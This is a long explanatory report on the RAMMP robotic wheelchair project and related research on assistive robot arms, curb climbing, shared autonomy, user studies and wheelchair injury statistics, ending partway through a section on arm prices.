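The approach took 13 seconds on average and the climb another 55, though the climbing time varied with the battery's charge and the pressure in the chair's air tanks. Crossing a 10-metre-wide road at walking pace takes about 8 seconds, so a user could spend far longer getting onto the pavement than crossing the road, and would spend most of that time at the edge of the traffic. The chair's final angle to the curb was off by about 1 degree on average and by 8 degrees from the worst starting position, but it still climbed safely.

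No wheelchair user took part in these runs. Sivakanthan and colleagues mention that users had mixed opinions in usability evaluations, some wanting a faster climb and others a safe and reliable one, but they give no ratings or numbers of participants. They also list conditions that the laboratory didn't reproduce, such as rounded corners, which the software can't handle because it assumes a straight edge, and bright light, which can overwhelm the camera's sensor. The software ran on a laptop, which they planned to replace with a smaller computer inside the chair.

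They suggest using deep learning to recognise the type of curb and the terrain, such as mud or grass. Meta's models could help here, because the geometric method treats any sufficiently wide raised surface as a place to climb. A trained detector might recognise that such a surface is a flower bed.

HERL had also combined a wheelchair with robotic arms before RAMMP, in the Personal Mobility and Manipulation Appliance (PerMMA). Cooper helped to develop it, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The university describes PerMMA in a single sentence and gives no participants, success rates, times or user ratings, so its account isn't enough to judge whether PerMMA was quicker or more reliable than the arms Cooper complains about. But PerMMA does qualify his claim that nobody had yet integrated robotic mobility with robotic manipulation, and RAMMP's novelty therefore has to lie in how closely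 the arm and base work together.

### RAMMS and the limits of simulation

Engineers can test each new version of the software tens of thousands of times in simulation, which they couldn't do with a person in the chair. RAMMP's virtual test environment is RAMMS (Robotic Assistive Mobility Manipulation Simulation). HERL's *Labs Earn Up to $41 Million ARPA-H Award for AI Breakthroughs* (2025) describes it as a platform for "precise, safe and scalable testing" in realistic simulated settings. HERL doesn't explain how RAMMS produces camera images or calculates contact between objects, so the accuracy of both is unknown.

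A robot simulator usually stores three-dimensional models of the machine and its surroundings. Many times a second, it calculates the forces on each part, moves everything accordingly and draws what the cameras would see. The control software receives these images and responds as it would on a real chair. Because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, engineers can measure the vision software's errors without labelling images by hand.

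Simulation works well for questions of geometry. MEBot's blind spot depended only on the positions of the camera and the curb, so a simulator with accurate dimensions could have revealed it before anyone built the test platform. The simulator could also show whether the arm can reach a low shelf without hitting the user's knees.

Light is harder to simulate because predicting when sunlight will overwhelm a depth camera requires an accurate model of that particular sensor. A clear drinking glass bends light and can cause errors in depth measurements, so a simulator that returns the true distance to the glass will make the task look easier than it is.

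Contact between objects causes a similar problem. A takeaway coffee cup bends when the gripper squeezes it, and its lid may come off. If the simulated cup is rigid, no run will fail because the arm grips too hard. Simulated successes can therefore count towards the 300 only for the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce.

Two studies by RAMMP's partner universities illustrate these limits, although neither used RAMMS. The first, *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (Leblebicioğlu, Özgül and Padır, 2026), tested route-planning software at Northeastern University in simulation and then on a real wheelchair. The better planner never hit a simulated pedestrian, but only when the chair was represented as a single point. With an ellipse of roughly the chair's real size, it averaged 14.3 collisions per trial in normal conditions and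 17.0 in a crowd. These figures count every time step of contact, so one long bump counts several times, and the simulated pedestrians were programmed to corner the chair.

The real chair's motors ignore very small joystick commands, which caused a problem that had not appeared in simulation. In simulation, the software steered towards the nearest point on its planned path, but on the real chair this could produce commands too small to move it. Leblebicioğlu and colleagues had to make the software aim at a point about half a metre ahead, which also stopped the chair from swinging left and right.

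The chair then completed eight reported runs among four walking people without a collision, covering about 159 metres in total. By the earlier calculation, the true collision rate could still plausibly be up to 31% of runs. The researchers add that people often move out of the way without thinking, so the pedestrians were partly responsible for the lack of collisions.

In half of these runs, a motion-capture system supplied the exact positions of the chair and the people, who wore reflective markers. In the other half, the chair used its own sensors. It usually estimated where people were standing to within 10 centimetres, and its largest error was 18 centimetres. Comparing the two conditions is a good way to separate planning errors from vision errors, and RAMMP could do the same with the arm by putting markers on a cup. The detector was YOLO11x, which is unrelated to Meta's models. The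 two cameras covered only 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead, so the researchers disabled reversing.

The other study, *SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026), from Purdue University, took place entirely in simulation. The researchers used a language model to predict whether pedestrians would give way, hurry or keep going at the same speed. The software could also steer around two people in conversation instead of between them, and it produced written explanations of its decisions. The researchers ran 360 trials comparing four navigation methods on the same layouts, and theirs did better in most of the social situations. But the simulated world was a flat square 10 metres wide in which the wheelchair and pedestrians were circles, and the software received everyone's position directly. The trials tested courtesy and route choice but did not test whether a camera could supply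 those positions.

### Papers and code

These two papers are the closest to published RAMMP research so far. ARPA-H funded both, and both come from laboratories in the project. Neither involves the April prototype or a robotic arm. The Northeastern team used a commercial wheelchair, a Quickie 500M with LUCI's sensor system, and switched off LUCI's collision avoidance to test their own.

In June 2026, RAMMP's website still listed no papers from the project itself. HERL's *news links*, which run into the last quarter of the year, add Meta's post and press coverage of the prototype. As of early December, the project appears not to have published a trial of the complete wheelchair.

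By March 2026, Cornell's EmPRISE Lab had published some of the RAMMP code on GitHub. The software can run on a single computer or on two, with one doing the heavy calculations and the other running the arm's controllers and emergency stops. The two-computer version looks safer, because a crash in the vision software would be less likely to disable the emergency stop.

In April, the month of the demonstration, the EmPRISE Lab's instructions ended with a command that starts a test of drinking actions, so outsiders can examine at least part of the software for the task that Stemmler performed. The repository had no packaged release. Outsiders can't tell from the code alone how often the cup reaches the user's mouth; the team would have to publish its test records.

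### Wheelchair users in the design

HERL calls its approach Participatory Action Design and Engineering, in which wheelchair users, clinicians and advocacy groups help to design the chair. Cooper told Pittwire that the team also consults people across the country through an online consumer group. HERL's website has a flyer for an Indiana University focus group on RAMMP. Kent, who prefers the term "user-led design", said that many of the researchers and principal investigators use wheelchairs themselves.

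MEBot's automatic alignment is the clearest result of listening to users, because it dealt with a difficulty they had reported. RAMMP's interviews have also affected its plans. Kent said that people want to decide from moment to moment how much the chair does for them, from controlling each motor themselves to leaving a whole task to the machine. This would let a user take over when the vision software works poorly, but it complicates testing. A detector's mistake may hardly matter while the user is steering but may spoil the whole task when the arm is working alone, so the team would need to count failures separately for different levels of control.

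ATDev also wants something like an app store where users can share what their chairs have learned. An action that worked in one person's kitchen might then run in another with different cups, lighting and furniture, so testing it only where it was learned would not be enough.

Involving disabled people from the start makes the chair more likely to do things they want. The chair still needs a trial, because people who help design a machine learn how it behaves. Stemmler had consulted on the project before she demonstrated the chair. Someone without that experience might take longer to get a coffee with it, or might ask a helper instead.

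## Studies of robotic arms with disabled users

HERL has not published a trial of the complete RAMMP chair, but other research groups have tested similar robots with disabled people, sometimes at home and over several days. These groups compared ways of controlling a robot and did not compare Meta's vision models with others. Their results can help show whether robot vision makes people more independent, but not how much DINO or SAM contributes.

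### Steering an arm by hand

Commercial wheelchair arms, including Kinova's Jaco, usually come with a joystick, and users have to switch modes several times even to pick up a cup, as Xiao and Cossovich explain in *VoiceGuard* (2026).

Besides the six movements that position and turn the gripper, the user needs a seventh command to open or close it. If a joystick can give $k$ commands at once, the number of modes is

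$$m = \left\lceil \frac{7}{k} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An ordinary two-way joystick therefore needs four modes, and one with a handle that also twists needs three.

Switching modes probably explains only a small part of the 10 to 15 minutes that Cooper gave for a sip. In an invented example, a button steps through four modes in a fixed order, so each change of mode takes two presses on average. If drinking from a cup requires 20 changes and each press takes two seconds, including a glance to check the new mode, switching takes 80 seconds. Judging distances by eye and correcting mistakes probably take longer than switching, and vision software could help with both.

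Practice and better controls also save time. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc et al., 2026) gives results from Cybathlon 2024, a competition in which disabled people complete everyday tasks with assistive robots. In the final, two competitors with chair-mounted arms took 97 and 126 seconds to get through a door, and 47 and 53 seconds for an eating task. Instead of an ordinary joystick, one used a tablet and a SpaceMouse, a knob that responds to pushes and twists in every direction, and the other used only a tablet. Competitors also train for the course, and Samuel Kunz, who steered ETH Zurich's robots in the same race, practised for about 40 hours. Cooper's estimate may therefore be fair for ordinary use, but trained people with good controls can do comparable tasks much faster.

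Many people have adopted the Jaco arm and get meaningful daily help from it, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). Vision software therefore has to improve on a tool that already gives some people more independence.

### Dividing the work

Shared autonomy covers several ways of dividing a task between a person and a robot. In a review of the field, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, distinguish them by who controls what and when. The two can take turns, as when a user picks a cup and the robot then reaches for it. They can control different movements at the same time, with the person moving the gripper and the robot keeping the cup upright. Or the software can blend their commands:

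$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that the arm carries out, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for full robot control. Suppose the user pushes the gripper straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second. The software has located the cup and calculates that the gripper should move 6 centimetres per second ahead and 4 to the left. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gripper moves 8 ahead and 2 to the left.

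Some systems raise $\alpha$ when the software is more confident about what the user wants. Mistakes then do more harm when the software is more confident. If it mistakes a kettle for the cup with a confidence of 0.9, the user has to work against the arm to correct its course. Farhadi and colleagues want the person to set the goals and be able to step in at any time. They warn that systems that often override users without a clear reason frustrate them and lose their trust.

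Yang and colleagues built this principle into their robot's navigation. The robot follows its planned route to another room only while the user signals it to go forward. If the user turns one way and the planner the other, the robot follows the user.

### A robot in the home

Yang and colleagues tested their system for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia from a neck injury 19 years earlier. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The sleeves picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and software turned the signals into commands for a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. He could also name an object aloud, and a detector called YOLO-E would locate it. The robot then helped line itself up with the object while he controlled the approach and the grasp.

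In the second week, he used the robot to drink from a cup every day. His time under manual control fell by about 33 seconds a day as he practised. With automatic alignment, it fell by about 55 seconds a day. His times were also more consistent with alignment, and their standard deviation under manual control was 2.3 times as large. But the researchers turned on alignment only on the ninth day, so he already had more than a week of practice.

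The time saving was larger for fetching an energy drink. Under manual control, he needed 738 seconds to drive the robot from the bedroom to the kitchen and pick up the can. With alignment and automatic navigation, he needed 517 seconds on average, or 30% less. This comparison rests on one manual attempt and two assisted ones, and much of the saving may come from navigation. The assisted attempts still averaged more than eight and a half minutes, not including the time to bring the drink back.

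Object recognition sometimes slowed him down. When he asked for a lid, the detector chose a two-coloured cup, which contributed to that attempt taking 75 seconds longer than with manual control. He learned to ask for the "cup with lid" and to keep objects within the camera's view. For nearby objects, manual control was sometimes just as fast, because he could watch the gripper through its cameras.

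He also needed other people to keep the system working. Training the software on his muscle signals took about 30 minutes a day, and the researchers typically retrained it twice a day. One of them stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary. A control error brought the arm into contact with his torso but did not injure him.

Kunz, who has limited use of his limbs and drives his wheelchair with his wrist, tried one of ETH Zurich's four-legged robots at home. When he said what he wanted, software matched his request to a map of objects it had recognised in the room, and the robot walked to the right one. He then used a lip-operated joystick to make the robot pick it up. He completed 13 of 15 runs without outside help, and fetching a drink took 97 seconds on average. In one failed run the software misrecognised his words, and in the other it could not calculate where the robot should go. Scheidemann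 and colleagues think he could have finished both by switching to manual control.

### Eating with a robot

Cornell's EmPRISE Lab, one of RAMMP's partners, has tested a machine much more like the planned wheelchair. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) used a seven-jointed Kinova arm that attaches to a power wheelchair or a movable stand. The arm changes tools to feed someone, hold a drink with a straw or wipe the person's mouth.

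The researchers first showed videos of the robot to 21 people who need help with meals and asked what they would want from it. Many answers were as much about the situation as the food. For example, people wanted to control the robot with a button while watching television, or have it move out of the way after each bite when they had company. One participant worried about turning to look at something and having the robot follow with the fork.

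In January 2025, two of the 21 used the robot at home for three meals each. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury, can barely move their head and needs the robot to put the food inside their mouth. This person created a new signal for the camera, holding their mouth open, because the usual brief opening would have triggered the robot during conversation.

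Both finished their meals with few interventions by the researchers. They said the robot gave them more control over the meal and a stronger sense of independence than their human caregiver did. These reports are the most direct evidence that a robot with vision can make disabled people feel more independent. However, both users are co-authors of the paper and had worked with the laboratory since November 2022, so they knew the robot unusually well and had a stake in its success. An occupational therapist who was new to the system also tried it and found it better than a version without personal settings.

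The University of Washington has tested a feeding robot for longer. Six people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used it for ten meals at home over five days, according to the university's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). Ko too is a co-author. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) compares the Washington and Cornell robots and concludes that no system yet combines social dining with individual settings for a wide range of people.

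People had used feeding robots at home before either study. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests with nine able-bodied people and eight people whose disabilities made it hard to eat unaided. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, also used that robot to feed himself at home. Researchers still test robots at home with one or two people at a time. These tests can reveal faults, but they are too small to predict how many people would benefit.

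### Volunteers without disabilities

Some of the most impressive results come from tests with people who are not disabled. Carnegie Mellon University's *VoicePilot Framework Enhances Communication Between Humans and Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) begins with the needs of people with motor impairments, but reports that none of the 11 older adults who tested the system was disabled.

The participants in *VoicePilot* were between 72 and 91 years old and gave spoken commands to Obi, a commercial feeding robot. A large language model turned each command into code. Most participants liked the system, and the median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7. They were less successful when they wanted something specific. Only six managed to get a quick scoop of food at the first attempt, and six had trouble changing the size of the scoop. The researchers mainly blame the robot's lack of vision,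 because it could not detect how much food was left in the bowl. The study is evidence that people can enjoy voice control without object recognition, though a camera could help with the scooping problems.

In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) tested 18 healthy volunteers. Each wore a headset that tracked their gaze and a cap that recorded brain signals. A volunteer selected a mug by looking at it for three seconds, then imagined an arm movement to tell the robot whether to use it for drinking or put it away. The robot brought the mug close to the volunteer's face in all 18 attempts. It failed only when putting the mug in a rack, in two of 20 attempts.

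The drinking task took 112 seconds on average, but the robot's two movements took just 39 seconds. The rest was spent selecting objects, confirming actions and drinking, so a faster arm would have saved little time. The volunteers rated the system's usability 77 out of 100. Their lowest score, 68, was for whether they could use it independently.

Eye-tracking glasses may be a simpler option for wheelchair users who can move their eyes but not speak. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes a system in which the user looks at a pictogram on an object, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. A detector then finds the same object through a camera on the robot. The software correctly interpreted the chosen object and task in up to 97.9% of measurements, but this figure does not cover grasping the object.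 The pictograms also make recognition easier than it would be in an ordinary kitchen.

Xiao and Cossovich mounted a low-cost arm beside a wheelchair tray and tested it with members of their laboratory. Xiao spoke 60 commands, some of them ambiguous or meant for another person, and the system handled 55 correctly. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and missed grasps caused most of the failures. It stopped in all 20 tests of the word "stop", usually within about a fifth of a second. By the earlier calculation for runs without a failure, the true rate of failing to stop could be as high as 14%. A study with wheelchair users is under ethics review.

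### Does object recognition reduce mental effort?

Meta claims that combining language with camera images "directly reduces the cognitive load" of picking up a cup and also reduces the switching between contexts that the task requires. Researchers usually measure such effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate burdens such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Several of these groups used a version of it.

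| Study | Who gave the ratings | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One man with quadriplegia | Same cup task with and without automatic alignment | Similar workload on the last day |
| Scheidemann and colleagues | One man with limited use of his limbs | Different tasks with and without automatic positioning | Mental demand of 2.2 with it and 4 without it, out of 7 |
| Jenamani and colleagues | Two disabled co-authors | No manual control | Low workload |
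| *VoicePilot* | 11 older adults without disabilities | No manual control | Low workload, without robot vision |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 healthy volunteers | No manual control | Moderate mental demand, low physical demand |

Only Yang and colleagues had a disabled person do the same task with and without object recognition. By the last day, he was faster with object recognition and rated the system as more usable, but his workload was about the same. With one participant and a few days of data, the study neither supports nor disproves Meta's claim.

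Kunz's ratings are more favourable, but the tasks he did entirely by hand were pouring water and plugging in his wheelchair, while the assisted ones included fetching an apple and turning off a lamp. Scheidemann and colleagues point out that two other assisted tasks, throwing away a tissue and heating food, also require precise movements, and he still found them less demanding than the manual tasks. This makes a real benefit more likely, but the ratings can't separate the effect of the assistance from the difficulty of each task.

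Meta's claim about switching is better supported. Someone who names a cup and lets the arm reach for it has less need to change joystick modes. But voice control adds other work. Yang's participant had to learn which words worked with the detector, and Kunz had to repeat requests that the speech software got wrong. His frustration ratings averaged 2.0 in the assisted tasks and 1.5 in the manual ones. A user may also have to watch the robot for mistakes, which takes attention even when it makes none.

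RAMMP could test the claim on a single chair. The same people would do the same tasks with object selection on and off, in random order and after equal practice. The team could repeat the test with a different backbone in the detector to learn whether DINOv2 matters.

### How much control people want

Users could find automation unwelcome even when it saved them effort. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a Jaco arm feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. The robot recognised the food in every version. In the least automated version, the user decided how the fork pierced the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it arrived. In the others, the robot made one or more of these decisions.

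The participants had no clear preference for more automation. The researchers then showed videos of the robot to eight more people online. These people leaned towards the least automatic version, despite the extra work, especially when they expected the robot to make certain mistakes often. The difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that people will accept extra work to keep control, but it is too weak to show that most would choose a slower arm over a faster automatic one.

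The participants preferred voice control when eating alone, but their ratings for a web page on a tablet rose when they ate with others. People with milder impairments expected more of the robot, perhaps because they compared it with what they could still do themselves. They might therefore be disappointed by an arm that satisfies someone who can't move their hands.

It is hard to separate a wish for control from distrust of a robot that makes mistakes. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a study that addressed this problem by having a researcher remotely operate the arm of a Stretch 3 as it fetched objects for people with paralysis in a simulated kitchen task. The study aimed to learn how fast people want a reliable robot to move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The results can guide the design of such a robot, but they can't show that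 vision software would make it reliable, because the researcher did the work that the software would do.

Another approach leaves the steering to the user but changes which movements the controls produce as the task proceeds. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* with 24 people with limited use of their arms, far more than in any of the home studies. Together they made 81 attempts at an everyday task, using three kinds of input device. Different people used different devices, so a comparison between devices also reflects differences between the people.

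Speed and control don't always conflict. *VoicePilot* concluded from participants' comments that a robot should work about as fast as a caregiver and that people should be able to adjust its movements and stop it. Owen Kent's plan to let RAMMP's users change the level of automation from moment to moment would meet both needs, as long as changing it doesn't become another mode to manage.

### One model or several

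RAMMP's detector finds the cup, and separate software then plans how the arm will reach it. The alternative is a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

Supporters of the single model argue that it can learn movements that are hard to program, such as opening an oven. Zhang and colleagues needed only about 90 minutes of recorded demonstrations to adapt an existing model, π0.5, to nine tasks. The model also does not need to be given the mug's position in metres, so an engineer does not have to convert pixels and depth readings into a target for the gripper.

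A separate detector is easier to check. If the arm misses a cup, engineers can look at the detector's box to see whether the detector or the planning software failed, and a user can reject a wrong box before the arm moves. New objects are also easier to add. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues designed their software so that others can adapt it to new objects and tasks, while Xiao and Cossovich had to train a version of their model on 50 demonstrations for each pair of object and destination. Their arm also succeeded less often when the lighting or background changed. Zhang's model cannot detect its own failures, so the robot times out after 40 seconds.

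The counterargument is that detectors also have trouble with lighting, and that a mistake at the first step ruins every later step, as when a participant in Yang's study asked for a lid and the robot lined up with a cup. Scheidemann and colleagues add that very thin or transparent objects are almost impossible to grasp automatically with today's sensors. A single model might learn to cope with poor depth readings, but its successes with a mug and an oven and its deliveries to a wheelchair tray don't show whether it can.

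Both groups added separate software around their single model. Zhang and colleagues used a detector to identify what the person was looking at and a safety filter to keep the arm from coming too close. Xiao and Cossovich used fixed rules to check each request before the arm moved, and their stop command bypassed the model. A wheelchair could similarly combine a detector for choosing the object with a learned model for difficult movements. Meta's models would then still help people choose a cup, but improving them would not prevent a missed grasp.

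Computing power is another obstacle. Xiao and Cossovich ran their model on an RTX 4070 graphics card, and the two arms in the offloading test did badly when a Jetson board ran their control model.

### An arm on the chair or a separate robot

Scheidemann and colleagues question whether the arm should be on the wheelchair. They argue that it makes the chair larger, heavier and harder to manoeuvre, and uses battery power that the user needs to get home. A chair can also carry only a fairly small arm. The iARM, a commercial model, lifts 1.5 kilograms, while the arm on their four-legged robot can carry 6. A separate robot can climb stairs, or empty the dishwasher while its owner does something else, and the wheelchair still works if the robot breaks down.

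The Cybathlon results slightly favour chair-mounted arms. ETH Zurich, the only team with separate robots, used two of them and came third in the final, completing eight of ten tasks. The two teams ahead of it completed nine each, and another team with a chair-mounted arm completed seven. The competitors had different disabilities and controls, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of mounting the arm on the chair.

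ETH Zurich was fastest in four tasks by its own timing, which stopped when Kunz could move on, because one robot could prepare or tidy up while he was busy elsewhere. It was not the fastest in any of those four by the official timing, which ran until the last robot had left. The team skipped the door because getting Kunz and both robots through it had taken about two minutes in practice. A single robot would have had less trouble, but it would still have to follow its owner through every door, while an arm on the wheelchair moves with the chair.

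A separate robot has a clear advantage when its owner is in bed and the wheelchair is across the room. Kent told The Robot Report that ATDev is considering remote control of the chair, so that someone in bed could send it to the refrigerator for a drink. The chair would then be a mobile robot too, but it would be wide and still unable to climb stairs.

Scheidemann and colleagues say that the Stretch, a smaller separate robot, is too weak for essential tasks such as opening doors. Yang's participant did open a door with one during his practice sessions, so the limit must depend on the door. Heavy doors in public buildings are harder to open, and they matter more for a wheelchair meant to work outside the home.

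Fitting an arm to a chair is also difficult. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had planned to use an arm on the team's own wheelchair, but participants could not easily leave their customised chairs, and each chair needed a different mount, so the team put the arm on a tripod. RAMMP avoids the mounting problem by developing the arm and chair together, but users would have to replace a chair that already fits them. Cornell's movable stand lets people keep their own chair, at least for meals.

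## Injury records, surveys and costs

Meta's post gives two national figures to show the need for a better chair: 5.5 million wheelchair users in the United States, and over 100,000 wheelchair-related injuries treated in emergency departments each year. The first figure is probably more than ten years old, and most of the people it counts would have no use for a robotic arm. Meta gives no year for the second figure, which probably includes many injuries that a camera could not prevent.

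### The 5.5 million wheelchair users

The first figure most likely comes from the US Census Bureau's *Americans With Disabilities* (Taylor, 2018), which reports that 5.5 million adults, or 2.3%, used a wheelchair in 2014. Interviewers collected the answers by telephone between September and November of that year. The count excludes children and people in nursing homes. It sets no minimum hours of use, so it can include someone who uses a manual chair only for long outings.

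Later sources have repeated the number without its date. The U.S. Department of Transportation did so in February 2024, when it proposed new rules for airlines. *Expensive, frustrating, demoralizing* (Mudrick, Breslin and Odierna, 2025) then cited the department for the number.

The number of wheelchair users may well be higher now. Nie, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Falls and Rehabilitation Use in Older Wheelchair Users*, found that wheelchair use among older Americans rose from 7.2% in 2011 to 10.6% in 2019. An earlier Census report, also called *Americans With Disabilities*, counted 2.2 million users aged 15 and over in 1997, but Taylor warns against comparing the 2014 results with earlier ones because the survey's method changed. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026) summarises a newer federal survey, which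 found that 18.6 million people had a condition that made travel difficult in 2022, a much broader group than wheelchair users.

Estimates also differ widely for the same age group. Rice, Peeler and colleagues (2025) put the number of older Americans who use wheelchairs or scooters at 1 million in *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults*. Taylor's figures imply about 2.6 million wheelchair users aged 65 and over, since people of that age used wheelchairs at about four times the rate of younger adults. The researchers probably counted different things, such as regular and occasional use.

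For RAMMP, the number of people who could use its chair matters more. According to *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls*, about 10% of wheelchair users drive powered chairs, which would be 550,000 of Meta's 5.5 million. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (Petrich, Jin and colleagues, 2021) cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs estimate that about 150,000 Americans could benefit from the wheelchair-mounted arms already on sale. That is less than 3% of the 5.5 million, though an arm that was easier to use might suit more people. The curb-climbing base could also help people who drive powered chairs and have good use of their hands.

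### The 100,000 injuries

National figures for injuries like these usually come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects records from a sample of emergency departments. Each case is weighted by the number of cases nationwide that it represents, and the sum of the weights is the national estimate. The 2024 sample contained 100 hospitals, of which 77 reported.

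An estimate of about 100,000 injuries is based on a few thousand actual cases. In 2024, the CPSC estimated 101,307 injuries involving nails and carpet tacks from 2,075 cases, and 110,015 involving nursery equipment from 3,823 cases. The standard error for groups of this size was about 10%, so an estimate of 100,000 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. The CPSC's 2024 summary doesn't list wheelchairs separately, so it can't be used to update Meta's figure.

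The system links injuries to products without establishing what caused them. One injury can count under up to three products, so a fall down a step in a wheelchair might count under both wheelchairs and stairs.

Dividing 100,000 injuries by 5.5 million users gives about one injury a year for every 55 users. This rate is rough because the two figures may come from different years, and the injury count may include nursing-home residents, whom the Census survey left out. The rate also combines manual and powered chairs, which tip over in different ways.

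### Which injuries a camera could prevent

Falls are common among wheelchair users. Nie and colleagues found that 56.1% of 417 older users living outside institutions had fallen. Some surveys give far higher figures because of how they chose their participants. In one described in Safety+Health's *Falls are a real concern for wheelchair and motorized scooter users*, 96% of 156 people had fallen in the past year, but the survey only included people who had fallen at least once in the past three years.

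It isn't clear how much the risk of falling differs between manual and powered chairs. In *Perspectives of wheelchair users with spinal cord injury on fall circumstances*, 13 of 23 people in manual chairs fell, as did 4 of 9 in powered chairs. With so few people in powered chairs, the true share of powered-chair users who fall could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

There is better evidence about how powered chairs tip. They are heavy and stable, and *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls* explains that they rarely tip when crossing low obstacles. They are more likely to tip sideways, and those accidents more often need medical attention. A chair can tip sideways when the wheels on one side drop off the edge of a pavement, so detecting drop-offs could prevent some of the more serious injuries.

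| Cause of injury | Could object recognition help? |
|---|---|
| Driving off an unseen curb or drop-off | Yes, if the chair finds the edge in time to stop |
| Hitting a person, wall or piece of furniture | Yes |
| Tipping on a slope | Partly, but depth and tilt sensors measure slopes more directly |
| Falling while getting into or out of the chair | Very little |
| A broken wheel, brake or frame | No |
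| Falling out of the seat when the chair jolts or stops | Partly, but a false alarm could also cause the fall |

*The brief window of time comprising a wheelchair transfer confers* estimates that US emergency departments treated an average of 3,924 people aged 65 and over a year from 2007 to 2017 for fractures from transfers, the moves into and out of the chair. That is about 4% of Meta's total, and it excludes younger people and other injuries. The researchers found these cases by reading the written description of each accident. Researchers could also count falls from curbs this way, which would show how many injuries RAMMP's vision system might prevent.

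Mechanical failures are also common. Studies over two decades found that 45% to 88% of users had a part fail within six months, according to *Older Wheelchair Users Recommend Age-Friendly Design Improvements to a Wheelchair Maintenance App*. Most of these failures probably injure nobody, but a camera pointed at the pavement will not detect faults such as a cracked caster.

The vision system could increase the risk from sudden stops. People who aren't wearing a seat belt can fall out when a chair stops unexpectedly, even if it stays upright. In an earlier experiment with a crash dummy, falls were less common with a seat belt, while driving speed made no significant difference. If the chair mistakes a shadow for a curb and brakes hard, it could throw its user forward. It should slow down gradually when it has room, and the developers should count false stops as well as missed curbs.

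Sensor systems already on the market, such as LUCI's, could show whether this technology prevents injuries. A fair study would compare LUCI's customers with people who have similar chairs without sensors, and researchers with no stake in the company should collect the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk from $p_1$ to $p_2$, by the usual 95% standard, each group needs about

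$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. If one user in 55 goes to an emergency department each year and the sensors halve that risk, the study needs about 2,600 people per group. Counting all falls would be easier. If half of users fall in a year and the sensors halve that too, 55 people per group are enough. But if the sensors prevent only one fall in ten, because most falls happen during transfers or for other reasons, the number rises to about 1,560.

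### What people want an arm to do

Petrich and colleagues describe a survey of 67 people before and after they received a robotic arm. Beforehand, they favoured picking up dropped objects and leisure activities, but after using the arm their preferences shifted towards work-related tasks. Caregivers tended to favour essentials such as taking medication. A team that relied on caregivers' answers, or only on what people wanted before using an arm, could therefore design for the wrong tasks.

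Xiao and Cossovich also report that fetching everyday objects is among the highest priorities of people with physical disabilities. They cite three earlier studies, including one on people with tetraplegia and one on people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles.

Petrich and colleagues instead measured how often people do each task. They combined data from sensors built into homes with images from three people who wore cameras for a total of 79 days. The most frequent task was opening and closing doors, cabinets and drawers, at 94 times a day, followed by using phones and other electronics. People ate or drank 4.4 times a day according to the home sensors and 8.8 times according to the cameras. Frequency is a poor measure of importance, though, because someone might drop a phone only once a week but have to wait until the evening for a carer to pick it up.

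Meta lists door buttons, cups and curbs as objects that RAMMP's first prototype can detect. Cups are a good choice because drinking is frequent and essential. Door buttons help with only a small part of the most frequent task, opening doors, because they work on automatic doors, which are mostly in public buildings. To open a bedroom door, a cupboard or Cooper's refrigerator, the arm has to find and pull a handle. Curbs matter for driving the chair but not for the arm.

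Dropped objects are the most important omission. Meta mentions a dropped set of keys as an example of an everyday surprise, but keys are not on its list. Dropped objects are also hard to cover with RF-DETR's fixed list, because people can drop anything. The planned move to SAM 3.1 would help with this. The arm would still have to reach the floor and pick up something small and flat, which may be harder than recognising it.

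### Prices and savings

In 2021, Petrich and colleagues put the price of an assistive arm at $20,000 to $35,000, including the gripper. They estimated that only a few hundred were in use outside research, mainly in Europe and North America. Kinova's Jaco arm weighed 5.7 kilograms and could lift 1.5 kilograms. A full half-gallon carton of milk weighs about 2 kilograms, so the Jaco could not have lifted one in Cooper's refrigerator task, however good its vision. Kinova's new arm for RAMMP may be stronger.

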